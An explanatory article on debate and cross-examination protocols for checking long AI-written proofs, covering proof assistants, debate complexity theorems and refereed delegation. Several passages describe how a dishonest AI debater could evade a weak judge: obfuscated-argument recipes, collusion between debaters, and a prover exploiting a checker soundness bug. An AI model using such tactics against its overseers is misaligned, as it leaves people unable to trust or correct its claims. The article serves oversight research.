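# Debate and mutual checking of AI-written proofs before release

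## Proofs, checkers and a judge with limited time

In debate and mutual checking, AI systems test proofs written by other AI systems. One system makes a claim and argues for it, a second searches the argument for a flaw, and a judge decides between them. The judge is a person or a simple program that can examine only a small part of the argument. AI safety researchers developed the idea to help people supervise systems that know more than they do. The problem has since become concrete in mathematics, where AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis. Some of the proofs are so long that nobody has read them in full.

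### Informal and formal proof

A proof is an argument that reaches its conclusion from accepted assumptions, by steps that each follow from what came before. Almost every proof that people read is an *informal proof*, one in ordinary mathematical language and meant for a reader. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, gives the proofs in textbooks and in most journal articles as the standard examples. Here is an informal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

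> Let *a* and *b* be even. Then *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n*, so *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is even.

The reader has to work out that 2*m* + 2*n* equals 2(*m* + *n*) because of the distributive law, and that *m* + *n* is a whole number. Nobody minds such small gaps here, but in a research paper the gap between two lines can take a specialist days to fill, and sometimes it hides a mistake.

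A *formal proof* has no such gaps. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition that David Hilbert laid down about a century ago: a proof is a list of formal statements *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ in which every *A*ᵢ is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, some *A*ⱼ and the implication *A*ⱼ ⇒ *A*ᵢ. Deciding whether a list fits this definition takes patience and no insight. It takes so much patience that Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article in this form. Computers have the patience, and mathematicians now write formal proofs in *proof assistants*, programs in which statements and proofs are code and which check that code mechanically. In Lean, the most popular of them among mathematicians, the theorem about even numbers can look like this:

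```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement that if *a* and *b* are each twice a natural number, then so is *a* + *b*. The sign ∃ means "there exists". The next three lines are the proof. The first two take *m* and *n* from the assumptions, and the third gives *m* + *n* as the required *k* and cites the distributive law, named `Nat.mul_add` in Lean's library. If the author had typed `m + m` instead of `m + n`, Lean would have reported an error.

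A theorem's statement and its proof are separate pieces of text, and a file can contain the first without the second. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows this with an even smaller theorem, 2 = 2, by putting the word `sorry` where the proof belongs. `sorry` is a placeholder that closes any goal without proving it, so a file that contains it is still missing a proof.

A reader has to judge whether an informal proof is correct, and AI systems have made that harder. A clumsy or confused write-up used to be a fair sign of a bad argument. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that AI-written arguments "will always look convincing", right or wrong. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems, OpenAI acknowledged that correctness in such specialized fields is hard to establish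 without expert review. Few experts can do that review, and their time is limited.

### Why checking is cheap, and why it can still be too much

Finding a proof takes far more work than checking one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) explain in *Provably safe systems* that a formal proof is a string of symbols, and that the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. An alphabet of *k* symbols gives *k*ⁿ strings of length *n*, so ten symbols and a length of 100 give 10¹⁰⁰ strings. A checker goes through only the one string it is given, and its running time can grow in proportion to the string's length. The whole checker for Metamath, one of the older proof languages, fits into 300 lines of Python.

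The exponential count exaggerates the difficulty of finding a proof, because neither people nor AI systems search blindly. In practice, though, finding a proof is still far harder than checking one. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with the company's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that control how the prime numbers are spaced. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT collected the results of the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), which records that one independently written checker accepted the full proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds.

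But that speed requires the right hardware. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes trying to compile Anthropic's AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after the company asked for an opinion on it. Buzzard's own computer quickly ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Such a machine is expensive for a mathematician, though an AI company can easily afford one.

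For a human reader the numbers are hopeless. Someone who spent five seconds on each line of the Riemann proof, eight hours a day without a day off, would need about eight years to reach the end, and five seconds is not enough to understand a line. A version in ordinary mathematical prose would not help much, since it runs to some 60,000 pages according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Alpöge had first given a figure of more than 250,000 pages, and later called that a joke.)

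The work of writing a proof used to limit its length, but AI has removed that limit. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to some 500,000 lines. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 26 times as long, and Anthropic's system generated it in 11 days. The number of proofs has also grown. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe in *On mass-produced math* how OpenAI released 722 papers on a single day in October 2026. Many of these papers came without a complete formal proof, so they can't be checked by running a checker for half an hour, and a person or an AI system has to read them.

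### Prover, critic and judge

The *prover* is the AI system that makes a claim and gives an argument for it. The *critic* is the AI system that looks for a flaw in that argument. The *judge* is the person or weaker program that decides the outcome and can inspect only a small part of what the prover wrote. In a *debate*, the prover and critic compete under fixed rules, and the judge decides who wins.

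An arrangement of this kind should be *complete*, meaning that a correct claim can always be defended successfully, and *sound*, meaning that the judge rejects a false claim, always or with high probability. Theorists require a proof checker to be strictly sound, so that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. One property without the other is not enough, because a judge could achieve completeness by accepting every claim or soundness by rejecting every claim.

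In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) quantify both properties for a human judge who questions a single AI prover. They want the judge to accept a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever answers the prover gives, and to accept a true claim from an honest prover with probability at least 1 − γ. In their example, a conference organizer must decide whether a schedule meets all *J* requirements about speakers and rooms. If the schedule violates any of them, an organizer who checks one at random will find a violation with probability at least 1/*J*.

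This guarantee holds however clever the prover is, but it is weak. Suppose there are 100 requirements and the schedule violates exactly one. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding the violation, the organizer must check 95 different requirements, which is almost as much work as checking them all. People also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues prove that a true claim is accepted with probability at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the prover answers adequately and the human checks correctly. If the prover always answers well and the organizer gets each check right 99 times in 100, the guaranteed chance of acceptance after 95 checks is 0.99⁹⁵, or about 38 per cent. More checks therefore give better protection against false claims but also more chances for a true one to be wrongly rejected.

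If a second AI system, acting as a critic, goes through the whole schedule and reports that requirement 62 fails, the organizer needs to check only that requirement instead of all 95. The remaining difficulties are whether the critic can find the flaw, whether it will report it, and what the organizer may conclude when the critic reports nothing.

Proofs are also harder to check than schedules. The organizer can compare two schedule entries against fixed records alone, but a step on page 300 of a proof may make sense only to someone who has absorbed the definitions on the pages before it. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a check that takes an algorithm little computation can still be hard for a person. A protocol for long proofs therefore has to direct the judge to the disputed step and make that step small enough to judge on its own.

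### Four questions in one

The question "is this proof right?" runs together at least four others:

1. Does each step follow from the ones before it?
2. Does the statement say what its author meant?
3. Is the checker itself reliable?
4. Does anyone understand the argument?

A valid proof may not prove what its author intended, even for the theorem about even numbers. If we replace the natural numbers in the Lean code with the rational numbers, which include fractions, and adjust the name of the distributive law to match, the proof still passes because every step still follows. But every rational number is twice some rational number, so every number now counts as "even" and the theorem is trivially true. Even a perfect checker can't detect this, because it compares the proof with the statement in the file and has no access to the author's intentions. A reader would spot the problem at once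 in six lines of code, but may well miss it in a theorem that rests on thousands of lines of definitions.

The third question arises because a checker is also software. Xena notes that Lean has had a soundness bug. An AI system rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted might come across the next one before people do. When the proof is informal, the checker is a referee or an AI critic, and the question becomes how often that checker misses an error.

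For the Riemann proof, the answers to the first three questions are about as good as anyone knows how to make them. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared the day after Alpöge's release, certifies the proof on several grounds. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two whose soundness has itself been formally proved, on the assumption that set theory is consistent.

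The communities used four criteria that Buzzard had published eight days earlier. None of the four concerns understanding, and on that point the communities only look forward, in their certificate, to the work that will explain the new ideas. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were and put this one last.

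How much that matters is debatable. *Epistemic Value of Proof*, a paper in the philosophy of mathematics, argues that formal correctness (the possibility of translating a proof into a formal system) is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. That seems plausible for a mathematician who reads proofs for their ideas, but much less so for someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true.

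### What "before release" means

Which of the four questions needs an answer depends on how someone plans to use the proof. *Release* here means a decision by a person or company to publish a proof or rely on it, with the results of some checks as evidence. It differs from acceptance by a journal, which may come much later or never.

A single proof can go through several such decisions. Alpöge decided to publish the Riemann code on 20 November. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities decided to vouch for it, based on checks that outsiders could repeat. A number theorist who builds on the result next year will make the decision again, probably by trusting the communities. Someone also has to take responsibility for any errors the checks missed. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, while stating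 that an AI system had generated the mathematical arguments.

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to prove things outside mathematics as well. They propose that AI systems supply machine-checkable proofs that software, hardware and even individual actions meet safety requirements that people specify, so that nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof. Whoever switched the software on would face the same decision as the publisher of a theorem, and a requirement that didn't match what people intended could lead to physical harm.

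## How a debate settles a long proof by inspecting one step

When a critic reports that requirement 62 fails, the conference organizer can confirm it with one look at the schedule. A critic that reports nothing is harder to interpret. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two systems compete, and one that lets its opponent's mistake pass is likely to lose, so its silence is informative too. One of the paper's test cases was a proof thousands of pages long.

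### The debate game

In the simplest version, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one system gains the other loses.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, Bob should have won, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

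The debaters in this example didn't list the merits of every destination. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points, objections and replies, and a debate follows a single path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters play well, because then a weak opening answer would have met a reply that beat it. A novice watching two strong Go players also relies on both of them playing well, since the novice can count the score at the end but can't evaluate the moves.

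The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They were able to prove a theorem for an idealized judge, but they treat the claim as a question for experiments when the judges are human.

### What a judge with limited time can decide

In the theorem, an algorithm *H* replaces the human judge. *H* runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time on an input of length *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and the theorem concerns which questions *H* can decide by judging their debate.

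On its own, *H* decides only what it can compute. If one debater may send it a message *x*, it can also decide questions whose answers it can check, such as whether a given statement has a formal proof of at most a thousand lines. If the opponent may reply with a message *y*, the question becomes whether there is an *x* such that *H* accepts for every *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every":

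∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question *q*, these formulas cover every problem in the class PSPACE.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The time can be extremely long, because a memory of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and a program may pass through a large share of them before it stops. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is in PSPACE, because a program can explore the possible games one at a time and keep only the current one in memory. Complexity theorists had long known that every PSPACE problem can be written as such a chain of alternating moves. This leads almost immediately to Irving and colleagues' theorem that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under whom optimal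 debaters produce the right answer.

The paper's example of counting primes, shown here with small numbers, helps explain the theorem. Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, but there are six. In each round she must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he says is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
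|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 0 to 7: 4; 8 to 15: 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 8 to 11: 1; 12 to 15: 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 12 to 13: 1; 14 to 15: 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 14: 0; 15: 1 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up, and then that 15 = 3 × 5 is not prime, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but whenever a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves is wrong too. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 rounds. The same halving works for any long deterministic computation. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, Bob says which half contains the error, and they continue until they disagree about a single step.

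Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem assumes Bob can tell which half is wrong, but for the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ he would need exact counts over ranges that no computer could search number by number.

The judge also doesn't need the full power of PSPACE to check a proof already written out in formal steps, because a computer can check it in polynomial time without debaters. But polynomial time can still mean eight years of reading for a person, as with the Riemann proof, so the important measure for a human judge is how much of the text they must read.

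### Cross-examination

A lie is easier to catch if the liar cannot change it during the debate. Irving and colleagues saw this in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs could see the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the programs took turns revealing. When the six pixels were chosen at random instead, the classifier named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. With debate, the honest program won 88.9 per cent of the games if the liar had to announce its false digit at the start. It won only 74.4 per cent if the liar did not have to name a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. The task is tiny and involves no language, so we can infer little from it about how people would judge arguments.

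Cross-examination demands the fullest possible commitment. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, credit the idea to Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, and use it in this form:

1. The prover writes out the entire argument as a numbered list of steps. Each step cites the earlier steps that it uses, and the last step is the claim itself.
2. The critic reads the list and names one step that, it says, does not follow.
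3. The judge reads that step and the earlier steps it cites, and nothing else. If the step follows from them, the prover wins. Otherwise the critic wins.

Suppose the prover claims that 7 + 8 + 6 + 9 = 31, when the correct sum is 30, and writes down the running totals:

1. After adding 8 to 7, the total is 15.
2. After adding 6 to the total in step 1, the total is 22.
3. After adding 9 to the total in step 2, the total is 31.

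The totals in steps 2 and 3 are both wrong, but only step 2 contains a mistake. If the critic names step 3, the judge adds 9 to 22, gets 31 as the prover did, and rules for the prover. If the critic names step 2, the judge adds 6 to 15, gets 21 instead of the prover's 22, and rules for the critic. So the critic has to name a step that doesn't follow from the one before it, not just one with a wrong total.

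At least one step does not follow from the steps it cites when the claim is false. If every step did follow, the first step, which cites nothing, would have to be an axiom or a given fact, so it would be true. The second could rest only on the first, so it would be true as well, and so on to the last step. But the last step is the claim, which is false. A critic that goes through the list in order will therefore reach a step that fails. The judge will see the failure too, and the prover cannot repair the step because the text is already fixed.

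A false accusation fails because every step in a correct proof follows from the steps it cites, so the judge will approve whichever step the critic names. A prover with a complete and correct proof therefore can't lose, however clever the critic is.

If the claim is true but the proof contains an error, the critic rightly wins. The judge learns that the proof fails, which is what someone deciding whether to publish it needs to know, but learns nothing about whether the theorem is true.

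Without a critic, the judge would have to check about 996,000 steps of a 1,048,576-step proof to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the one bad step. In cross-examination, the critic does that search instead.

The protocol assumes that each step is small, but the steps of an informal proof often are not. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. The other answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge understands neither, so the debaters have to break the lemma into smaller inferences until they reach one that the judge can assess by its logical form alone. The accuser has to stand by the claim that this was the *first* mistake, so they can't switch to another page when the accusation starts to fail.

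Irving and colleagues admit that this picture will leave readers uneasy. They ask whether people are good at checking inferences whose words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. These worries seem justified insofar as the judge is a person. A program can judge a step without understanding the lemma involved, but someone must first write the lemma in a form the program can read.

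### Twenty-three bits for a million steps

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly how little a judge needs to read. Their measure, *debate query complexity*, is the smallest number of bits a judge must read from the question and the debate transcript to decide correctly against any dishonest strategy. It does not count the length of the transcript or the effort of the debaters.

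They describe a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and put out one. An AND gate, for instance, puts out 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Everyone knows how the wires run. The prover writes down the output of every gate, and the critic writes down the number of one gate whose output is wrong given its inputs. If the circuit has *s* gates, the judge needs at most

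log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. Here log₂(*s*) is the number of binary digits that it takes to pick out one gate among *s*.

For a computation with 1,048,576 gates, which is 2²⁰, the judge reads the following:

- 20 bits that the critic wrote, giving the number of the disputed gate
- 1 bit that the prover wrote, the claimed output of that gate
- 2 bits for its inputs, which are either earlier outputs that the prover claimed or bits of the original question

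The judge therefore reads 23 bits in total, while the prover writes more than a million and the critic checks all of them. The judge looks up whether the gate is an AND or an OR and checks the three values against that gate's truth table. If the prover has simply written the wrong final answer for its side, the critic can point to the last gate and the judge will see that error too. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit to what the judge reads.

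In the older style of debate, the two sides trace the circuit from the output back to the question one gate at a time, and the judge reads one bit for each layer plus one more. For a shallow circuit, this is fewer bits than cross-examination needs. But a circuit with 1,048,576 gates may well have 1,024 layers, and the judge would then read 1,025 bits, compared with 23 in cross-examination.

A step in a proof is much larger than a gate. When the same scheme is applied to a proof in Hilbert's format, the judge reads the disputed line and the two earlier lines it cites, each of which is a whole formula. A proof has no fixed wiring, so the judge must also read which two lines the prover cited. For a proof of 1,048,576 lines, the judge reads three formulas and three 20-bit addresses. To reduce this to 23 bits, the debaters would have to argue about the inner workings of a proof checker with 1,048,576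 gates, and the judge would use the same logic to check a single AND gate instead of a line of the proof.

No protocol can do much better. If a judge reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, there are fewer than 2^ℓ places the judge might look. If the right answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, every one of those bits must be among these places, or the judge could never notice a change in it. So 2^ℓ must be greater than *n*, and ℓ greater than log₂(*n*). For example, a circuit of 1,048,575 gates can determine whether a string of 1,048,576 bits contains an odd number of 1s, so 23 bits are enough for this question, and the lower bound shows that at least 21 are necessary. Randomness hardly helps, since a randomized judge who may err a third of the time still needs at least log₂(*n*) − 3 bits in the worst case.

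Brown-Cohen and colleagues also showed that a judge who reads *O*(log *n*) bits, meaning at most some constant times log *n*, can decide exactly the problems in the class PSPACE/poly. These are the problems solvable with polynomial memory plus an "advice" string of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. No debate with polynomially many turns and a judge of polynomial size can decide more, so reading so few bits doesn't reduce what the judge can decide.

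One half of the proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own computation. It starts with a debate whose judge reads the whole transcript and then computes for a long time. The prover now also writes out, gate by gate, the computation this judge would have done, the critic points to one gate, and a new judge checks only that gate. The other half uses the fact that a judge who reads only *O*(log *n*) bits can choose among only polynomially many places to look. The debaters can therefore leave out every round the judge would never consult, and a polynomial-size table, supplied as the advice, can list what the judge does in each case.

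Brown-Cohen and colleagues take these results as strong theoretical support for using debate to supervise AI. The results do support it, but more narrowly than the figure of 23 bits suggests. Their analysis assumes debaters of unlimited power and a judge who never errs, and it leaves open whether debates between actual language models scale in this way. The number of bits is also a poor measure of how hard a step is for a person to judge.

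### Honest debaters with limited computing power

A theorem about optimal debaters is of little use for training a real system if the honest side needs unlimited computing power to win, for example because it must search through every possible solution. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras set out to drop the assumption of unlimited power for the honest debater while keeping it for the dishonest one. They call a debate *doubly efficient* if the judge does very little work and the honest debater wins with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited power.

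Cross-examination meets this standard. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, an honest prover runs through them once and writes them down. An honest critic also runs through them once, compares the results with the prover's text and names a step that doesn't match. Each needs time proportional to about *T* log *T*, which is only slightly more than it takes just to solve the problem. The opponent's extra computing power doesn't help, because it can't make a wrong step follow from the earlier ones.

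The model represents human judgement as an *oracle*, a source that answers short yes-or-no questions and whose inner workings the protocol cannot use. A computation may consult it at many steps. In an informal proof, the question might be whether a competent reader would accept a line, given the two it cites. The debaters have learned to predict what people would answer, and they rely on those predictions when they write or attack an argument, though they are free to lie about them. The judge asks actual people, but only about the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that with this arrangement the number of questions to people stays constant, however long the argument becomes. They need two competing debaters because the famous theorems about single provers can fail once a computation includes such an oracle.

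People also disagree, so a second theorem deals with an oracle that answers at random, as if each question went to a different person. The prover must state a probability at each step that uses the oracle. In one example, an AI system reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out, claiming that three in four people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic objects, the judge asks a sample of people and checks whether the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

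Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires the final answer to be stable, meaning that if every oracle probability shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K*ε, for some constant *K*. The average of many people's answers is stable in this sense. An answer that depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even is unstable, because changing one of them reverses it. For stable computations, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap between these probabilities.

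The number of human answers still does not grow with the length of the argument, but it grows with *K*², and the constant is very large. For *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge detect an error of 1 in 600 in the stated probability, which takes about 20 million samples by the formula given. A more careful analysis could surely reduce that number, and the authors' Lean version of the theorem uses different constants, but "a constant number of human judgements" does not mean a few. This is less of a problem in mathematics than in the caffeine review, because competent readers usually agree on whether a sufficiently small step follows, and then a single question is enough.

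All of this requires a complete written argument that people could check from beginning to end if they had the patience. The honest critic has only polynomial time, so it can find a bad step by going through the list of steps only if that list exists and is not exponentially long. In the halving debate, the prover never writes everything down, and the critic has to know which half is wrong without being able to inspect it. A dishonest prover can exploit that with an obfuscated argument, which takes little time to write but exponential time to refute.

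For a mathematical proof, the theorem also leaves out the prover's work of finding the proof, which may take any amount of effort. The honest debaters' time counts only once they have the proof. Theorists call the proof a *witness*, and the computation under debate is the routine work of checking it line by line. This fits the situation in 2026 fairly well, when AI systems find proofs that people don't have time to read.

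Brown-Cohen and colleagues want people to answer questions only while the debaters are in training. Afterwards, the two systems still debate, but nobody judges, and the user trusts the prover's output unless the critic points out a flaw. A company does much the same when it releases a proof because its AI critic found nothing wrong.

### Competing provers before AI safety

The mathematics of debate is much older than its use in AI safety. In 1981 Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer studied *alternating* machines, which make "there is" moves in some states and "for every" moves in others, as if two players with opposite aims took turns controlling it. They proved that such machines, running for polynomial time, can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues' theorem is this result with AI systems as the two players and a judge making the final check.

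Theorists are still finding out how weak the judge can be. In a protocol from *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026), a prover and a refuter simulate an alternating machine that reads its input in many places at once. The judge secretly picks one of these places at random and follows only that one. A prover who lies about what the machine reads at any place risks being caught, because the judge may be following that place. The judge repeats this check for several rounds.

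In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied refereed games, in which two provers of unlimited computing power compete before a polynomial-time verifier. Their games needed fewer rounds to decide PSPACE problems than the usual proofs with one prover. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* recounts that, with polynomially many turns, refereed games can decide every problem solvable in exponential time, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger. The extra power comes from letting the verifier question each prover in private, whereas in a debate both sides hear everything.

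Cloud computing gave the idea a practical use. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2012), in *Two protocols for delegation of computation*, considered a customer with a weak computer who pays others to run a long program but does not trust them. If the customer hires two or more servers and at least one is honest, the customer is sure to get the correct result. When the servers disagree, the customer acts as referee. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes the procedure for any number of servers. The referee searches by repeated halving for the last moment at which all the servers agree on the state of the computer's memory. To reduce how much the referee has to read, the servers send only a hash of the memory, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the contents do. The referee then carries out the next step itself and eliminates every server whose fingerprint does not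 match. Each pass eliminates at least one server, so the procedure must end.

*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) uses the same halving procedure as Irving and colleagues' debate, but applies it to ordinary software and replaces the human judge with a program. It presents Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, which its developers tested on commercial cloud servers and found efficient for both sides. The referee does not have to interpret anything, because the processor's rules determine the next step. For mathematical proofs, the closest equivalent to this referee is the kernel of a proof assistant.

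*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) applies the method to machine learning. A researcher wants to know which of two AI models predicts better, but each test requires an expensive experiment. Two competing provers report the results of all the tests. If they disagree anywhere, the researcher runs one of the disputed experiments and then uses the reports of whichever prover was right.

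Their definition assumes that one of the provers follows the rules honestly. They add that the guarantees often seem to hold when both provers are selfish and want opposite things, and they point to commercial systems that reward telling the truth. The difference matters for AI debaters because a developer can't assume that one of the two AI systems is honest, and so has to rely on their opposing interests.

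### The premises of the guarantee

Cross-examination promises that a prover with a correct proof can always win and that a prover with a false claim will lose to a good critic. The promise depends on the following premises:

1. The prover, the critic and the judge know the exact claim before the debate starts, and it means what the people who will rely on it think it means.
2. The prover writes out the whole argument before the critic replies, and cannot change it afterwards.
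3. If every step follows from the steps it cites, then the claim is true.
4. The judge can tell whether a single step follows by looking only at that step and the steps it cites, and gets this right.
5. If some step does not follow, the critic can find such a step with the computing power it has.
6. The critic does better by reporting a flaw than by staying silent, and the two systems do not work together against the judge.
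7. A prover with a true claim can produce an argument whose every step passes the judge's check. Without this premise, the judge may reject true theorems.
8. Where a step depends on human judgement, the debaters can predict fairly accurately what people would answer, and small errors in those predictions do not change the conclusion.

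## Flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination depends on a complete written argument. In the original debate game, Alice, the prover, expands only the subclaim that Bob, the critic, disputes, so Bob has to know which part contains the flaw before seeing that part in detail.

In 2020, after a year of debates between people, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that Bob often doesn't know. They called the result an *obfuscated argument*. It is an argument for a false conclusion with these properties:

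- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that no simple search is likely to hit one of those steps.
- Neither debater knows where they are.

An honest Bob can say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest Bob can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, a prover who vouches for it and a critic who insists that it contains a mistake. Even in the flawed argument, almost every step the judge might check is correct.

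### A number whose factors nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody had found when they wrote. Showing that such a number isn't prime is easy, even without knowing its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, then by Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 must have smaller factors, but the calculation doesn't show that they are 7 and 13.

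Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Only possible factors up to its square root matter, and there are about 2¹⁰²⁴ of them. Alice splits this range at a number *X* and argues that neither part contains a prime factor. Bob knows that at least one part does, but he can't tell which. If he could reliably tell, he could find the factors by repeated halving. So he guesses, and Alice splits the part he chose in two again. After about 1,024 rounds, the judge checks a single possible divisor, and the chance that Bob's guesses have led to the right one is about 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴.

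The premise that the critic can find a bad step with its computing power fails here. Without a written list of steps, that premise is an extra assumption about Bob's abilities, and for RSA-2048 it amounts to assuming that he can factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a debate. The honest side could probably persuade a judge that factoring is much harder than following the proof that a primality test works, so Bob's failure to find a mistake in Alice's argument means little. They are more worried by a general recipe, which they also give for formal logic.

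Alice wants to defend a false statement *F*. She picks a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true and that neither debater can settle, for example that the 10⁴⁰th decimal digit of π is even. Then she claims *A*, and she claims *A* ⇒ *F*. Because *F* is false, exactly one of these two claims is false. She defends each of them in the same way, using fresh statements *B* and *C*, and now has four claims:

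| If *A* is | and | then the only false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| true | *C* is true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| true | *C* is false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| false | *B* is true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| false | *B* is false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |

Each of the four claims is false with probability 1/4, and the logic that joins them is valid. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 claims, exactly one of which is false, and Bob has no reason to suspect any one more than the others.

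Claims about the digits of π would look out of place in a debate on another subject, so the practical recipe asks for subclaims that an honest debater might plausibly make. Each subclaim should probably be true if Alice's answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. After many rounds, Alice is either defending something true or has collected substantial false assumptions that let her easily defend a false answer.

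### What happened when people debated physics

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the experiments that led to this. In late 2019 their team at OpenAI had people who understood a physics problem debate it in front of a judge who did not, with one debater assigned a wrong answer. One question was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the debate.

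The early, free-form debates were not reliable even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or shifted between two meanings of a phrase such as "the iceberg's displacement". Tighter rules, including an early form of cross-examination, helped with both problems but not with arguments too big for either debater to understand.

By 2020 Barnes and Christiano believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published three such arguments as trees of subclaims, and saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of them except to look at every node. Honest arguments were also unwieldy. Two honest trees had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim for the honest side to win.

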